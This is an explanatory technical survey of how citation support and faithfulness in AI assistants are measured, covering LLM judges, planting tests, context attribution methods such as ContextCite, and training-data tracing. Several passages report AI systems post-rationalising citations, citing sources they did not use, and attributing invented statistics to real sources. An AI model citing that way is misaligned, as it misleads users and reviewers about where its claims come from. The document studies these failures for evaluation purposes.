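In the AIS study, five trained raters judged each example, and pairs of them agreed on whether the source supported the text 88% to 92% of the time. They agreed with experts less often, 86% of the time for news summaries and 78% for one of the question-answering sets. In one example, the answer was about John Mayer, but the source mostly gave only his surname. The experts rejected the answer, while the raters accepted it, perhaps because they knew who he was.

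Percentages like these include agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random in that judge's usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In Thakur and colleagues' study, human judges and GPT-4o chose the same label, out of three, for 56% of 6,742 sentence–passage pairs. The study's label counts imply a chance agreement of about 34%, so kappa is about 0.33.

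Most of the disagreement involved partial support, the middle category. GPT-4o labeled 18% of the pairs "no support", while people gave that label to 35%, often including pairs that GPT-4o had labeled as partial support. Agreement was higher, at 72%, on other topics where people saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Some of that increase may come from people deferring to GPT-4o's label.

Human labels aren't always better than GPT-4o's, however. When another person reviewed 537 disagreements, they sided with GPT-4o in about half and with the original human judge in about a third. The human judges had missed statements in the middle of a passage or had apparently relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o had overlooked details at the end of sentences and treated a shared theme as partial support. Human and GPT-4o judgments still produced similar rankings of the competing systems, so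 an LLM judge may be good enough for comparing systems even if it is unreliable for a single sentence.

Entailment models need less computation but make less nuanced judgements. The one used in ALCE agreed with human judges at a kappa of 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision. Agreement on precision was lower partly because the model could not recognise partial support. Gao and colleagues also used the model's recall score to pick the best of four answers. On one dataset, this raised measured recall by 8.6 points but human-judged recall by only 4.6. When a developer optimises an assistant against an automatic judge, some of the measured gain is likely to come from the judge's mistakes.

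Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, used five automatic judges to check the citations in the same set of answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the judge. On claims with human labels, the most lenient judge accepted 90% of the supported claims but also 46% of the unsupported ones. The strictest, an entailment model, accepted only 25% of the supported claims and 3% of the unsupported ones. Three of the judges were about equally good at scoring supported claims above unsupported ones, so much of the spread came from differences in the judges' cut-offs. Error rates from different papers therefore can't be compared unless the papers used the same judge and procedure.

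These three judges also flagged different citations. When one judge flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. This is likely to happen whenever bad citations are rare. If 50 of 1,000 citations are bad and a judge is right 90% of the time about both good and bad ones, it will flag 45 bad citations and 95 good ones.

Validations from 2026 vary widely, and the differences have a pattern:

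- *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) had a judge compare medical claims with short word-for-word quotations. On 70 pairs, kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86 for every pairing of the judge and two human annotators.
- *Verified Misguidance* (2026) checked GPT-4o mini against three annotators on 200 samples for each of five classification tasks, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.88.
- In *GANDR*, two law-trained annotators agreed with each other at 0.85, but the automatic checker agreed with them at only 0.28 on four labels. It was much better as a simple alarm for claims with a support problem, with an F1 of 0.84.
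- *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found agreement of 80% to 90% between several judges and one annotator. GPT-5.2 was stricter than that annotator and flagged 12 claims the annotator accepted, while Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is easier when the evidence is short and there are few labels. Fine distinctions are the least reliable, especially the one between a source that contradicts a claim and one that doesn't mention it. *LLMpedia* (2026) found its lowest agreement on that distinction. A human expert reviewed 99 claims that its judge had divided equally into supported, refuted and insufficient evidence, and counted 37, 24 and 38. Errors on individual claims had partly cancelled out in the totals, which helps a researcher who wants an overall rate but not a customer with one doubtful claim.

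LLM judges also have biases. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) lists three from earlier research, which are favouring an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because the judge's own model wrote it. The first two matter mainly when a judge compares whole answers. For citations, a more serious problem is that judges may accept a passage just because it is on the right topic.

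In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave fourteen model configurations the text of a cited page and asked whether it supported the legal proposition it was cited for. The citations came from real legal documents, but some had been changed to name an unrelated case, and others to give the wrong page of the right case. The configurations caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs.

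The models that caught more errors often raised more false alarms. In court opinions, GPT-4o found 61% of the wrong pages but also flagged 35% of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 found 37% and flagged 4%. Telling models to check the cited page specifically helped them find more errors but also led to more false alarms. Some apparent misses may be correct, because a neighbouring page can support the same point and legal analysts agreed with the test's labels only 84% to 88% of the time. However, this disagreement is too small to explain all the misses.

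Goo and colleagues propose a way to use an imperfect judge. They collect *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported, sort them by the judge's support score from lowest to highest, and take the score at position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the cut-off, where $\alpha$ is the share of bad citations they are willing to miss. With 99 examples and $\alpha=0.1$, *k* is 90, so the software flags every citation that scores no higher than the 90th example. This catches at least 90% of new bad citations on average, provided they resemble the examples. The condition is hard to meet. A cut-off based on easy examples, where the passage came from elsewhere in the same paper, caught only 37% of more realistic errors.

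### Paywalls, long pages and vague claims

A judge can't assess a page that the software failed to open. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that its judge labelled 2.7% of 6,852 citations "unverifiable", and that in 24% of those cases the judge's reasoning mentioned refused access. Medical citations often led to paywalls, while for legal citations the judge tended to confirm only that the case existed. Legal sources can also be hard to access. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that the official database of US federal court records charges by the page, and that free collections are incomplete.

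Onweller and colleagues count both blocked pages and pages that no longer exist as failed links. The result is the same for a customer, but a developer needs to know whether the assistant invented an address or the publisher blocked the software. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates dead pages and blocked access from claims that the retrieved evidence doesn't support. This requires the full record of what the assistant tried to open.

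Long pages cause a different error when the software passes only the start of a document to the judge, because a rule on page nine will then appear to be missing. Goo and colleagues found that cutting documents short this way multiplied the apparent rate of unsupported citations several times, so they moved a window through the whole passage instead. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters when judging whether the pages are on topic, which is less risky because the topic is usually clear early on.

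A vague claim is hard to check even when the judge has the right text, because it may be unclear what would count as support. "The shop has a generous returns policy" could mean that 30 days is longer than the law requires, longer than other shops allow, or simply pleasant. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026) compared an LLM judge with experts on long scientific reports and found the experts' own judgments notably subjective. A judge and an expert may therefore disagree even when neither has made a clear mistake. Splitting a vague sentence into atomic claims doesn't help if the pieces are still vague.

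### Finding which agent introduced an error

It is harder to keep an answer's claims supported by its sources when the information passes through several language models. A deep research system writes long reports with citations by dividing the work among several agents, each a language model with its own task. Typically a searcher extracts or summarises web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. If a report on five shops gives the wrong return period for one of them, comparing it with the shop's web page reveals the error but not which agent made it.

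*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares each agent's output with the input that agent received. For each sentence, an LLM judge looks for supporting text in the input. If there isn't enough, the error is a hallucination. The judge then sets aside any input that had no citation, and if the rest no longer supports the sentence, the agent has relied on uncited input. Finally, the judge checks whether the sentence has no citations or leaves out a source it needs.

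They applied the test to three open-source systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench, a set of research questions, with 110 to 200 sentences or snippets for each system. The table gives the percentage with an error.

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracted snippets | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
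| Planner | 22.0 | – | – |
| Reporter, which writes chapters | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents that worked on one document at a time made the fewest errors. AI-Q's searcher did well when it copied snippets from single pages and badly when it summarised all the results of a search together. The underlying model probably matters too. AI-Q and MS-Agent used stronger models for their orchestrators than for their researchers, while TrajectoryKit used one small model throughout. Hirsch and colleagues did not swap the models to test this.

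They also traced errors in the final reports backwards. Citation recall was 59% for AI-Q, 29% for MS-Agent and 7% for TrajectoryKit, and they attributed 85%, 53% and 100% of the errors respectively to the orchestrator. AI-Q's orchestrator had a high share even though its researcher had more than twice the orchestrator's error rate. One reason is that many of the researcher's sentences never reached the report. Another is that the method starts from the orchestrator and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator.

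AI-Q and TrajectoryKit also made different kinds of errors. About 31% of AI-Q's final errors were hallucinations, and most of the rest were lost or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, 95% were hallucinations, often precise statistics attributed to real sources that didn't contain them. A developer could fix many of AI-Q's errors by preserving citations in full, but that would fix few of TrajectoryKit's.

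Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes for AI-Q, each on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original snippets, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without citations. Each raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%, with no clear change in report quality. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The error labels are also uncertain, since the automatic verdict matched the human one on 76% of the 50 sentences checked, with a kappa of 0.62.

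This study used the pages in each system's log instead of downloading them again, which avoids paywalls and later edits. But the method requires those logs, so a customer who has only the finished report can't repeat it.

### Supported but false, unsupported but true

If the shop's assistant says "You have 14 days" and links to the old policy, the answer is wrong even though the citation fully supports it and recall and precision are both 100%. Legal citations can fail in the same way when a later court has overturned the cited decision. *Who Checks the Citations?* notes that the large free databases don't record whether a precedent is still good law, so a checker that relies on them would miss this.

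In the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) framework, Rashkin and colleagues treat the source as a given and recommend judging its quality separately. They also found that only 54% of the summaries journalists had written for their own news articles were fully attributable to those articles. Many of the others were presumably true but contained information that the articles did not.

Models also make claims that are true but unsupported. On ALCE's set of "why" and "how" questions, ChatGPT covered 19% of the expected points when it answered without retrieved passages and 12% when it had them. Its citation recall was 16% for the first set of answers, whose citations were added afterwards, and 51% for the second. An evaluator who looked only at citations would therefore have chosen the less complete answers.

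The name of a measure can obscure the difference between an unsupported claim and a false one. Onweller and colleagues report "factual accuracy" of 39% to 77% for models from the leading companies, but they give a score of 0 whenever the cited page doesn't mention the fact or the judge is uncertain. GPT-5.4, for example, had working links 100% of the time and pages on the right topic 94% of the time, but its fact score was 48%. So about half its citations did not clearly support their claims, though some of those claims may well be true.

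*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, asks its judge for one verdict on whether the cited source supports the claim and another on whether the claim is factually correct. The judge may use only the cited source for the first verdict, but may also use other evidence for the second. The instructions forbid the judge from using that other evidence to make up for a bad citation, or from treating a failed download as a contradiction. Given both of the shop's policies, a judge following these instructions should mark the 14-day answer as supported by its citation but contradicted as a fact.

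## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

A judge can confirm that the current returns policy supports "You can return a laptop within 30 days", but not that the model used the policy to write it. To find out, researchers change the context, run the model again and check whether the answer or the citation changes.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful citation. The system must have retrieved the document as context, the document must support the statement, and it must have causally affected the statement. Tests of citation support check only the second condition. If software searches for a matching page after the answer is complete, the citation fails the first. A post-rationalised citation can meet the first two conditions but fail the third.

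It is hard to test directly whether a cited document caused the answer, so Wallat and colleagues give two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its answer or reach the same answer by other means, such as another document or its weights. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer doesn't change, the citation shouldn't change either. A citation that fails either condition is suspect, but meeting both doesn't prove that it is faithful.

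The first rule is hard to apply because the output doesn't show how the model reached its answer. If engineers change the policy to 45 days and the assistant still answers 30, the model may never have used the policy, or it may have used the policy for its original answer and the forum post after the change.

Abbas and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the value everywhere. They find a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and ask again. If the model gives the false value, they conclude that it used the passages, and if it repeats the original value, that it relied on memory. They discard cases where it gives both values or neither. They also discard questions that contain the value, because they can't edit the question. In the laptop example, engineers would write "45 days" in both the current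 policy and the forum post. An answer of 45 would suggest that the model took the figure from the passages, but wouldn't show which of the two it used.

The edit also creates a conflict between the passages and the model's memory. A model that first wrote "30" from memory may switch to "45" when every passage contradicts it. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, argue that tests of this kind confuse where an answer came from with how the model resolves a conflict. So the 1.2% to 15.7% of claims that Abbas and colleagues traced to memory are, strictly, claims on which the model kept to its memory when the passages contradicted it.

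### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested the second rule, about irrelevant documents, on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave the model questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real user questions answerable from Wikipedia, with five passages for each question.

In one experiment, after the model had answered a question, researchers took a short statement it had cited a source for, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. They then asked the question again. The added words convey nothing on their own, so a model that cites documents for their content should not start citing this one. In the laptop case, engineers might add "within 30 days" to a page about printer ink. If the assistant then cites the ink page for the returns limit, it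 has probably matched the words rather than used the page's content.

The result depended on which document they planted the words in. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the answer had already cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

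Wallat and colleagues summarise this as post-rationalisation in up to 57% of citations, but the figure does not measure the share of a model's ordinary citations that are post-rationalised. A citation that moves to the ink page shows that a few words can determine the choice of source, but the earlier citation of the policy may have been faithful. A citation that doesn't move may still be post-rationalised, because a model that answers from its weights and then picks the passage with the best support will pass the test every time. The test also assumes that the added words don't change how the model reaches its answer, which Wallat and colleagues acknowledge they did not check.

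### Repeating the test with a control

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) repeats the planting test with a control that the original lacked. It also tests whether training a model to give correct answers makes its citations more faithful.

They compared four models with 7 billion parameters. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general open model. The other three, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, are search agents that other groups had made from it by reinforcement learning. In this training, software scores the model's final answer against a reference answer, and the weights change so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Because all four models have the same base, differences between them must come from the later training.

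Each model answered about 500 questions from each of four datasets. NQ, QAMPARI and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web text. The test went as follows:

1. The model received five passages, which BM25 had selected, and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. For each cited sentence, software chose the four consecutive words with the most characters and added them to the end of a passage that the answer had not cited.
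3. The model answered again with the same instructions. The passage it had originally cited was still in the context.
4. Software found the new sentence that best matched the old one and checked whether it now cited the altered passage. Two sentences counted as a match if the words they shared made up at least 30% of all the different words in both.

In one case, the question was who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The base model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The software then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

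The table gives the percentage of cited sentences whose citation moved to the altered passage.

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan describe the base model's rate on the Wikipedia datasets as roughly one in seven. This fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. The rate on RAGTruth is much lower for every model, perhaps because its passages are web text or its answers are longer. A rate from one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave on a shop's own pages.

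#### Why the control matters

A citation of the altered passage counts as an effect of the planted words only if the model would not have cited that passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate without planted words:

$$\text{effect}=P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{words planted})-P(\text{cites passage}\mid\text{no words planted})$$

In the main version of the test, the second term is zero. The software always picked the most probable token, so removing the planted words restores the original context and the original answer, which did not cite that passage for that sentence. The percentages in the table therefore already show the effect of planting the words.

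Another version of the test shows how badly a raw rate can mislead. The software planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then counted any citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer. Without the planted words, the rate is 100%, because the software chose only passages that the answer cited. With them, the base model's rates were 79% to 90%, so planting slightly reduced the number of citations. Taken alone, those rates would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalisation.

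| Dataset | Cited anywhere, words planted | Cited anywhere, no words planted | Effect, cited anywhere | Effect, same claim only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 84% | 100% | −16 points | +13 points |
| QAMPARI | 79% | 100% | −21 points | +13 points |
| HAGRID | 82% | 100% | −18 points | +20 points |
| RAGTruth | 90% | 100% | −10 points | +11 points |

The last column counts only citations attached to the claim that supplied the planted words. By this stricter measure, planting changed the citations, but only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

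In a third version, the software replaced an uncited passage with one from an unrelated question and then planted the words in it. This changes two things at once, so the control needed new runs with the unrelated passage but without the planted words. In those runs, the models cited the unrelated passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control doesn't explain why the rate fell from 57% in the original study to 14% on NQ, because both figures refer to relevant passages that the model had not cited, where the control rate is zero. Wallat and colleagues counted only cases in which the statement reappeared, which raises the rate, but this explains only part of the difference. In Khan and Bhuyan's runs without planting, the four chosen words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers. If every moved citation fell within a group that size, the 14% would rise to 23% at most. The model and the citation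 format are more likely reasons. Command R+ can attach several citations to one statement, so it can cite both the altered document and the original, whereas Khan and Bhuyan made their models choose between them.

#### What training on correct answers changed

Rewarding correct answers brought no clear improvement in citations. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ reliably from the base model on any dataset. R-Search had a higher rate than the base model on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3 percentage points. This is roughly what one would expect, because an agent that finds the right answer earns the same reward whether it cites the right passage or the wrong one.

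The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points. On NQ, an improvement that large would halve the base model's rate, so the study could have missed a smaller but still useful one. For Search-R1 on NQ, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.9 points better than the base model to 4.2 points worse.

The test also differed from the agents' training, in which they learned to search repeatedly. Here they received five fixed passages and could not search for more. This made the comparison fair, because all the models had the same evidence, but it doesn't show how the agents cite when they choose their own pages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so the two models' results come from partly different sets of questions. The study had no model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate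 the effect of the reward from the effect of further training in general.

All four models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the study used only one English prompt. The planted words always came at the end of the passage, so some citations may have moved because the model gives more weight to text there.

Khan and Bhuyan also mention a competing interpretation, which they did not test by reading the cases. The altered passage contains words from the claim, and the model is told to answer only from the passages, so it may be following instructions when it cites that one. How convincing this is depends on which words are planted. Their rule would select "return a laptop within" from the sentence about laptops, leaving out the number of days. If an assistant cited the ink page because of those four words, the cited page wouldn't give the limit. Planting "laptop within 30 days" would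 make the citation easier to defend.

Research on a model's internal workings may help explain why a few words have this effect. *How Do LLMs Cite?* ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each question, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. The researchers copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for an opening citation bracket over a full stop. The preference depended heavily on whether the name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, so the model may produce the citation and the answer through separate processes. The study can't confirm this because it did not trace how the model produced the answer.

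### Measuring the influence of each source

The planting test gives a rate over many questions, but if a customer complains about one answer, the shop's engineers need to know which texts influenced that answer. Context attribution methods score each part of the context by its influence on a particular statement. *ContextCite* introduced one of the best known methods, which works in five steps.

1. Software splits the context into *d* sources, usually sentences.
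2. It draws a random list *v* of *d* ones and zeros, in which each source has an even chance of either. It removes the sources marked 0 and measures the probability *f*(*v*) that the model gives to the original statement. The model doesn't write a new answer. The software supplies the original words and reads off their probabilities.
3. It converts the probability to a logit:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

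4. After repeating this for *n* random lists, it finds the linear formula that best predicts the logits from the lists. A method called LASSO does this by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(w\cdot v_i+b-\operatorname{logit}f(v_i)\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

5. The weight $w_j$ is the score of source *j*.

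Step 3 is necessary because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, and a sum of separate effects could easily exceed 1. A logit can take any value. The penalty in step 4 sets many weights to exactly zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. The penalty also keeps *n* small. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random removals were enough to score 98 sentences.

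Suppose the laptop question comes with only two texts, the current policy (30 days) and the old one (14 days). They allow only four combinations, so the engineers can try them all. The probabilities here are invented.

| Texts in the context | Probability of "30 days" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Both policies | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Current policy only | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Old policy only | 0.20 | −1.39 |
| Neither | 0.40 | −0.41 |

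Without the penalty, the best linear fit gives the current policy a score of 3.47 and the old policy a score of −0.86. Adding the current policy raises the logit by 3.58 when the old policy is in the context and by 3.35 when it isn't, and 3.47 is the average of the two. The old policy's negative score means that it made "30 days" less likely, an effect that a list of citations cannot show.

A cited page that supports a statement and has a high score comes close to meeting all three conditions for a faithful citation. If the page supports the statement but has a score near zero, post-rationalisation is one of several possible explanations.

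#### Checking the scores

*ContextCite* uses two measures to check whether attribution scores are right. The top-*k* log-probability drop is the fall in the log-probability of the statement when someone removes the *k* highest-scoring sources:

$$\text{drop}_k=\ln P(\text{statement}\mid\text{full context})-\ln P(\text{statement}\mid\text{context without the top }k)$$

Removing the current policy gives a drop in log probability of ln 0.90 − ln 0.20, or 1.50. Another method might rank the old policy first, but removing that policy raises the probability to 0.95, which gives a drop of −0.05. The first method therefore found the more influential source.

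The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests the whole set of scores. The tester draws new random lists $v_1,\dots,v_m$, adds up the scores of the sources that each one keeps, and compares these sums with the actual probabilities:

$$\text{LDS}=\rho\bigl(\{f(v_1),\dots,f(v_m)\},\ \{w\cdot v_1,\dots,w\cdot v_m\}\bigr)$$

Here $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the values. In the example, the sums are 3.47 for the current policy alone, 2.61 for both, 0 for neither and −0.86 for the old policy alone. The probabilities are in the same order, so the LDS is 1, the highest possible. A proper test would use combinations left out of the fit.

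The paper tested ContextCite with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on question answering and news summaries. With only 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat four simpler methods on these measures. One of the four, adding up the model's attention weights for each source, worked almost as well with Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini. In another test, the researchers hid instructions in the context that changed the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time.

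Texts that seem to have little to do with the answer can also influence it. In Faizan and Alharthi's example of uncited influence, the question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The researchers removed ten documents one at a time and found that passages about other American filmmakers affected the output.

### When the model already has the answer in its weights

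The four invented probabilities describe a model that depends heavily on the policy. Suppose another model was trained on so many 30-day return policies that it assigns this limit a high probability for any shop. Both models give "30 days" a probability of 0.90 with the current policy in the context. Without the policy, the probability falls to 0.20 in the first model and to 0.88 in the second.

| | With the policy | Without it | Difference in logits | Log-probability drop |
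|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.20 − (−1.39) = 3.58 | 1.50 |
| Second model | 0.90 | 0.88 | 2.20 − 1.99 = 0.20 | 0.02 |

The policy's effect on the logit is about 17 times as large in the first model. We can conclude only that the second model didn't need the policy. It may still have read "30 days" from the page, even if it could have produced the same figure without it. An engineer who treats the low score as proof that the policy is irrelevant might remove the only page that entitles the customer to a refund.

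Redundant sources in the context cause a similar problem, but removing sources at random partly solves it. If the policy and the forum post both say 30 days, about a quarter of the random lists remove both, and the probability then falls. This method cannot, however, remove what the model learned in training.

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (July 2026), Trinh, Zhu and Szyller created this overlap deliberately. They further trained three open models on a collection of cybersecurity documents, so that they had a version of each model from before and after this training. They then built 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the training collection and three from other documents.

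The researchers tested ContextCite and three other methods: AttriBoT, a faster way to estimate the effect of removing each source; TracLLM, which searches long contexts for influential text; and TokenShapley, which gives Shapley-style scores to tokens. All four had trouble with the overlap. The researchers compared how each method ranked the passages before and after the extra training, using a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. They also used the scores to guess which passages the model had already learned, assuming that a relevant passage with a low score was probably in the weights. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random guessing.

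The usual measures don't reveal this weakness because they also work by removing text. Removing the policy has almost no effect in the second laptop model, so a method that scores the policy near zero has predicted the effect correctly. In the same paper, ContextCite reached an LDS of 0.97 with Llama 3 8B on one set of questions.

Trinh and colleagues therefore added a test based on correct answers. They measured how much of the benefit of the full context remained with only the top-ranked passages, and how much disappeared without them. With the largest model, Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three passages kept the entire benefit. Removing them lost only 44% of it, because the other passages could partly replace them. So a source can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary, and a single removal score can't measure both.

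Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the score is for. Trinh and colleagues want a passage that supports a correct answer to keep its score even after the model has learned the same facts. But *ContextCite* is meant to measure what caused a statement, and removing a source the model no longer needs has a smaller effect. A lower score after training is therefore correct for this narrower purpose. The result on telling the two kinds of passage apart is a more practical warning, though it relies on rules the researchers added to the methods. Models may also store facts differently when they are trained further on a few documents than they do in their original training, and they may have seen some of the supposedly new material before.

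Changing the policy on the page to 45 days would show whether the second laptop model can answer from the page when it contradicts what the model learned in training. It would not show whether the model used the page when the two agreed.

Brink and colleagues avoid both removal and conflict by looking at the model's hidden states while it writes. They built pairs of Wikipedia passages for which only one source of knowledge was available. If a model could already recall a name, they removed it from the passage so that the model had to rely on memory. Otherwise, they left it in. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden states, to tell the two cases apart. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the probe reached an F1 of up to 0.96. A classifier that saw only the passages scored about 0.66, so differences in wording explain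 part of the result but not most of it.

When both the passage and the weights could supply the answer, the probe classified 87% of answers as coming from the passage. If that is right, a removal test will often give a score near zero to a page that the model did use. Nobody has independent labels for these cases, so the 87% is unverified. The probe also did much worse, at 0.72, when a passage contained the right answer in an unrelated sentence. It works best for short factual answers, needs access to the model's internal values, and must be retrained for each model.

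### What these tests cost

The engineers can run the planting and value-swap tests on a rented model, because the tests only require editing the context and asking again. Khan and Bhuyan ran their whole study on free cloud hardware. If the assistant samples its tokens at random, the engineers should run each version many times, because a single changed answer could be due to chance.

Attribution scores need more computation. If the assistant's context has 800 sentences, removing them one at a time takes 800 runs of the model, plus one with the full context. ContextCite used between 32 and 256 runs in its tests. Each run gives the probability of every token, so engineers can use the same runs to score every statement in the answer. They need access to those probabilities, which a rented model may not provide.

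Attribution takes more computation in conversations with many steps. If an assistant searches, writes a note and then answers from the note, attribution may identify only the note. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies attribution repeatedly, first to the answer, then to whatever influenced it, and so on back to the original sources. With ContextCite as the scoring method and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the model, this raised the share of true sources found from 42% to 86%. But each use of ContextCite took 64 runs over the conversation, compared with one for a method based on attention.

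Some cheaper methods save computation by answering a different question. Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, want to divide payment fairly among the publishers whose pages a search assistant uses. Their software asks a language model to split an answer into key points and to score how well each source supports each point. For any set of sources *I*, the value is

$$U(I)=\sum_j w_j\max_{i\in I}v_{i,j}$$

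where $v_{i,j}$ is the support that source *i* gives to point *j*, and $w_j$ is the importance of the point. Only the best source for each point counts, which makes exact Shapley values easy to calculate. Suppose the policy supports "30 days" with a score of 1.0 and the forum post with 0.6. They share the first 0.6 equally and the policy gets the remaining 0.4, so the policy receives 0.7 and the forum post 0.3.

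Patel and colleagues report that this takes less than 6% of the tokens needed to calculate Shapley values by trying every set of sources, and that it agrees well with people's judgments of which sources are relevant. But the method never reruns the assistant's model with different sources, so the policy would get 0.7 in both laptop models, and would still get 0.7 if the model had never received it. The method may be a reasonable way to pay publishers, but it can't reveal a post-rationalised citation.

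*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, November 2026) reduces the number of runs while still measuring the effect on the model. Its method estimates how removing each source would change the answer's probability. It treats every source as having a dial from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). Backpropagation, a standard technique, calculates in one pass how the answer's log-probability responds to a slight turn of each dial. These slopes alone can give badly wrong estimates for complete removal, because the response may grow or shrink as the dial turns. The method therefore moves many dials at once in random directions, measures how the slopes change, and uses the results to estimate the missing part of the effect. It directly tests the few sources whose estimates are most uncertain.

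For *n* sources and a permitted error $\varepsilon$, the number of model evaluations grows no faster than

$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

up to a constant factor. The second term doesn't contain *n*, so beyond a certain length, a longer context needs no more evaluations. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles them. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor.

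The guarantee depends on a condition they call stability, which requires the more complicated effects of turning the dials to shrink quickly. Their evidence that language models meet this condition comes from running one prompt with 12 short news items on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters. The results were consistent with stability, but they call the experiment a proof of concept and say removing the 12 items one by one might have been faster. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run and requires access to the model's weights. Because the method estimates the effect of removing each source, it would still give the policy a score near zero in the second laptop model.

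## Tracing an answer to the training data

Suppose the shop's assistant has no search function and tells a customer they have 30 days to return a laptop. If the log contains only the customer's question and a system prompt that doesn't mention returns, the figure came from the model's weights, and the assistant has no source to show. Training used each document to adjust the same billions of numbers, and the finished model contains no record of which document changed which number. If the customer asks for a source, the model can write a web address, but that is also generated text. Methods such as *ContextCite* can't trace the answer either, because they only measure the influence of the context.

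Tracing the answer to the training data could mean finding documents that contain the same words or finding documents that changed the model's behaviour, and these may not be the same documents. Thousands of pages that say "you have a month to send it back" could have made "30 days" a likely answer without containing the words "30 days", while a page that contains the assistant's exact sentence may have had no effect on the answer.

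### Finding the same words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, describe a system that searches a model's entire training data for exact matches with its answer. It works with the OLMo models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The search has five steps:

1. The software finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A match can't run past the end of a sentence or begin or end partway through a word.
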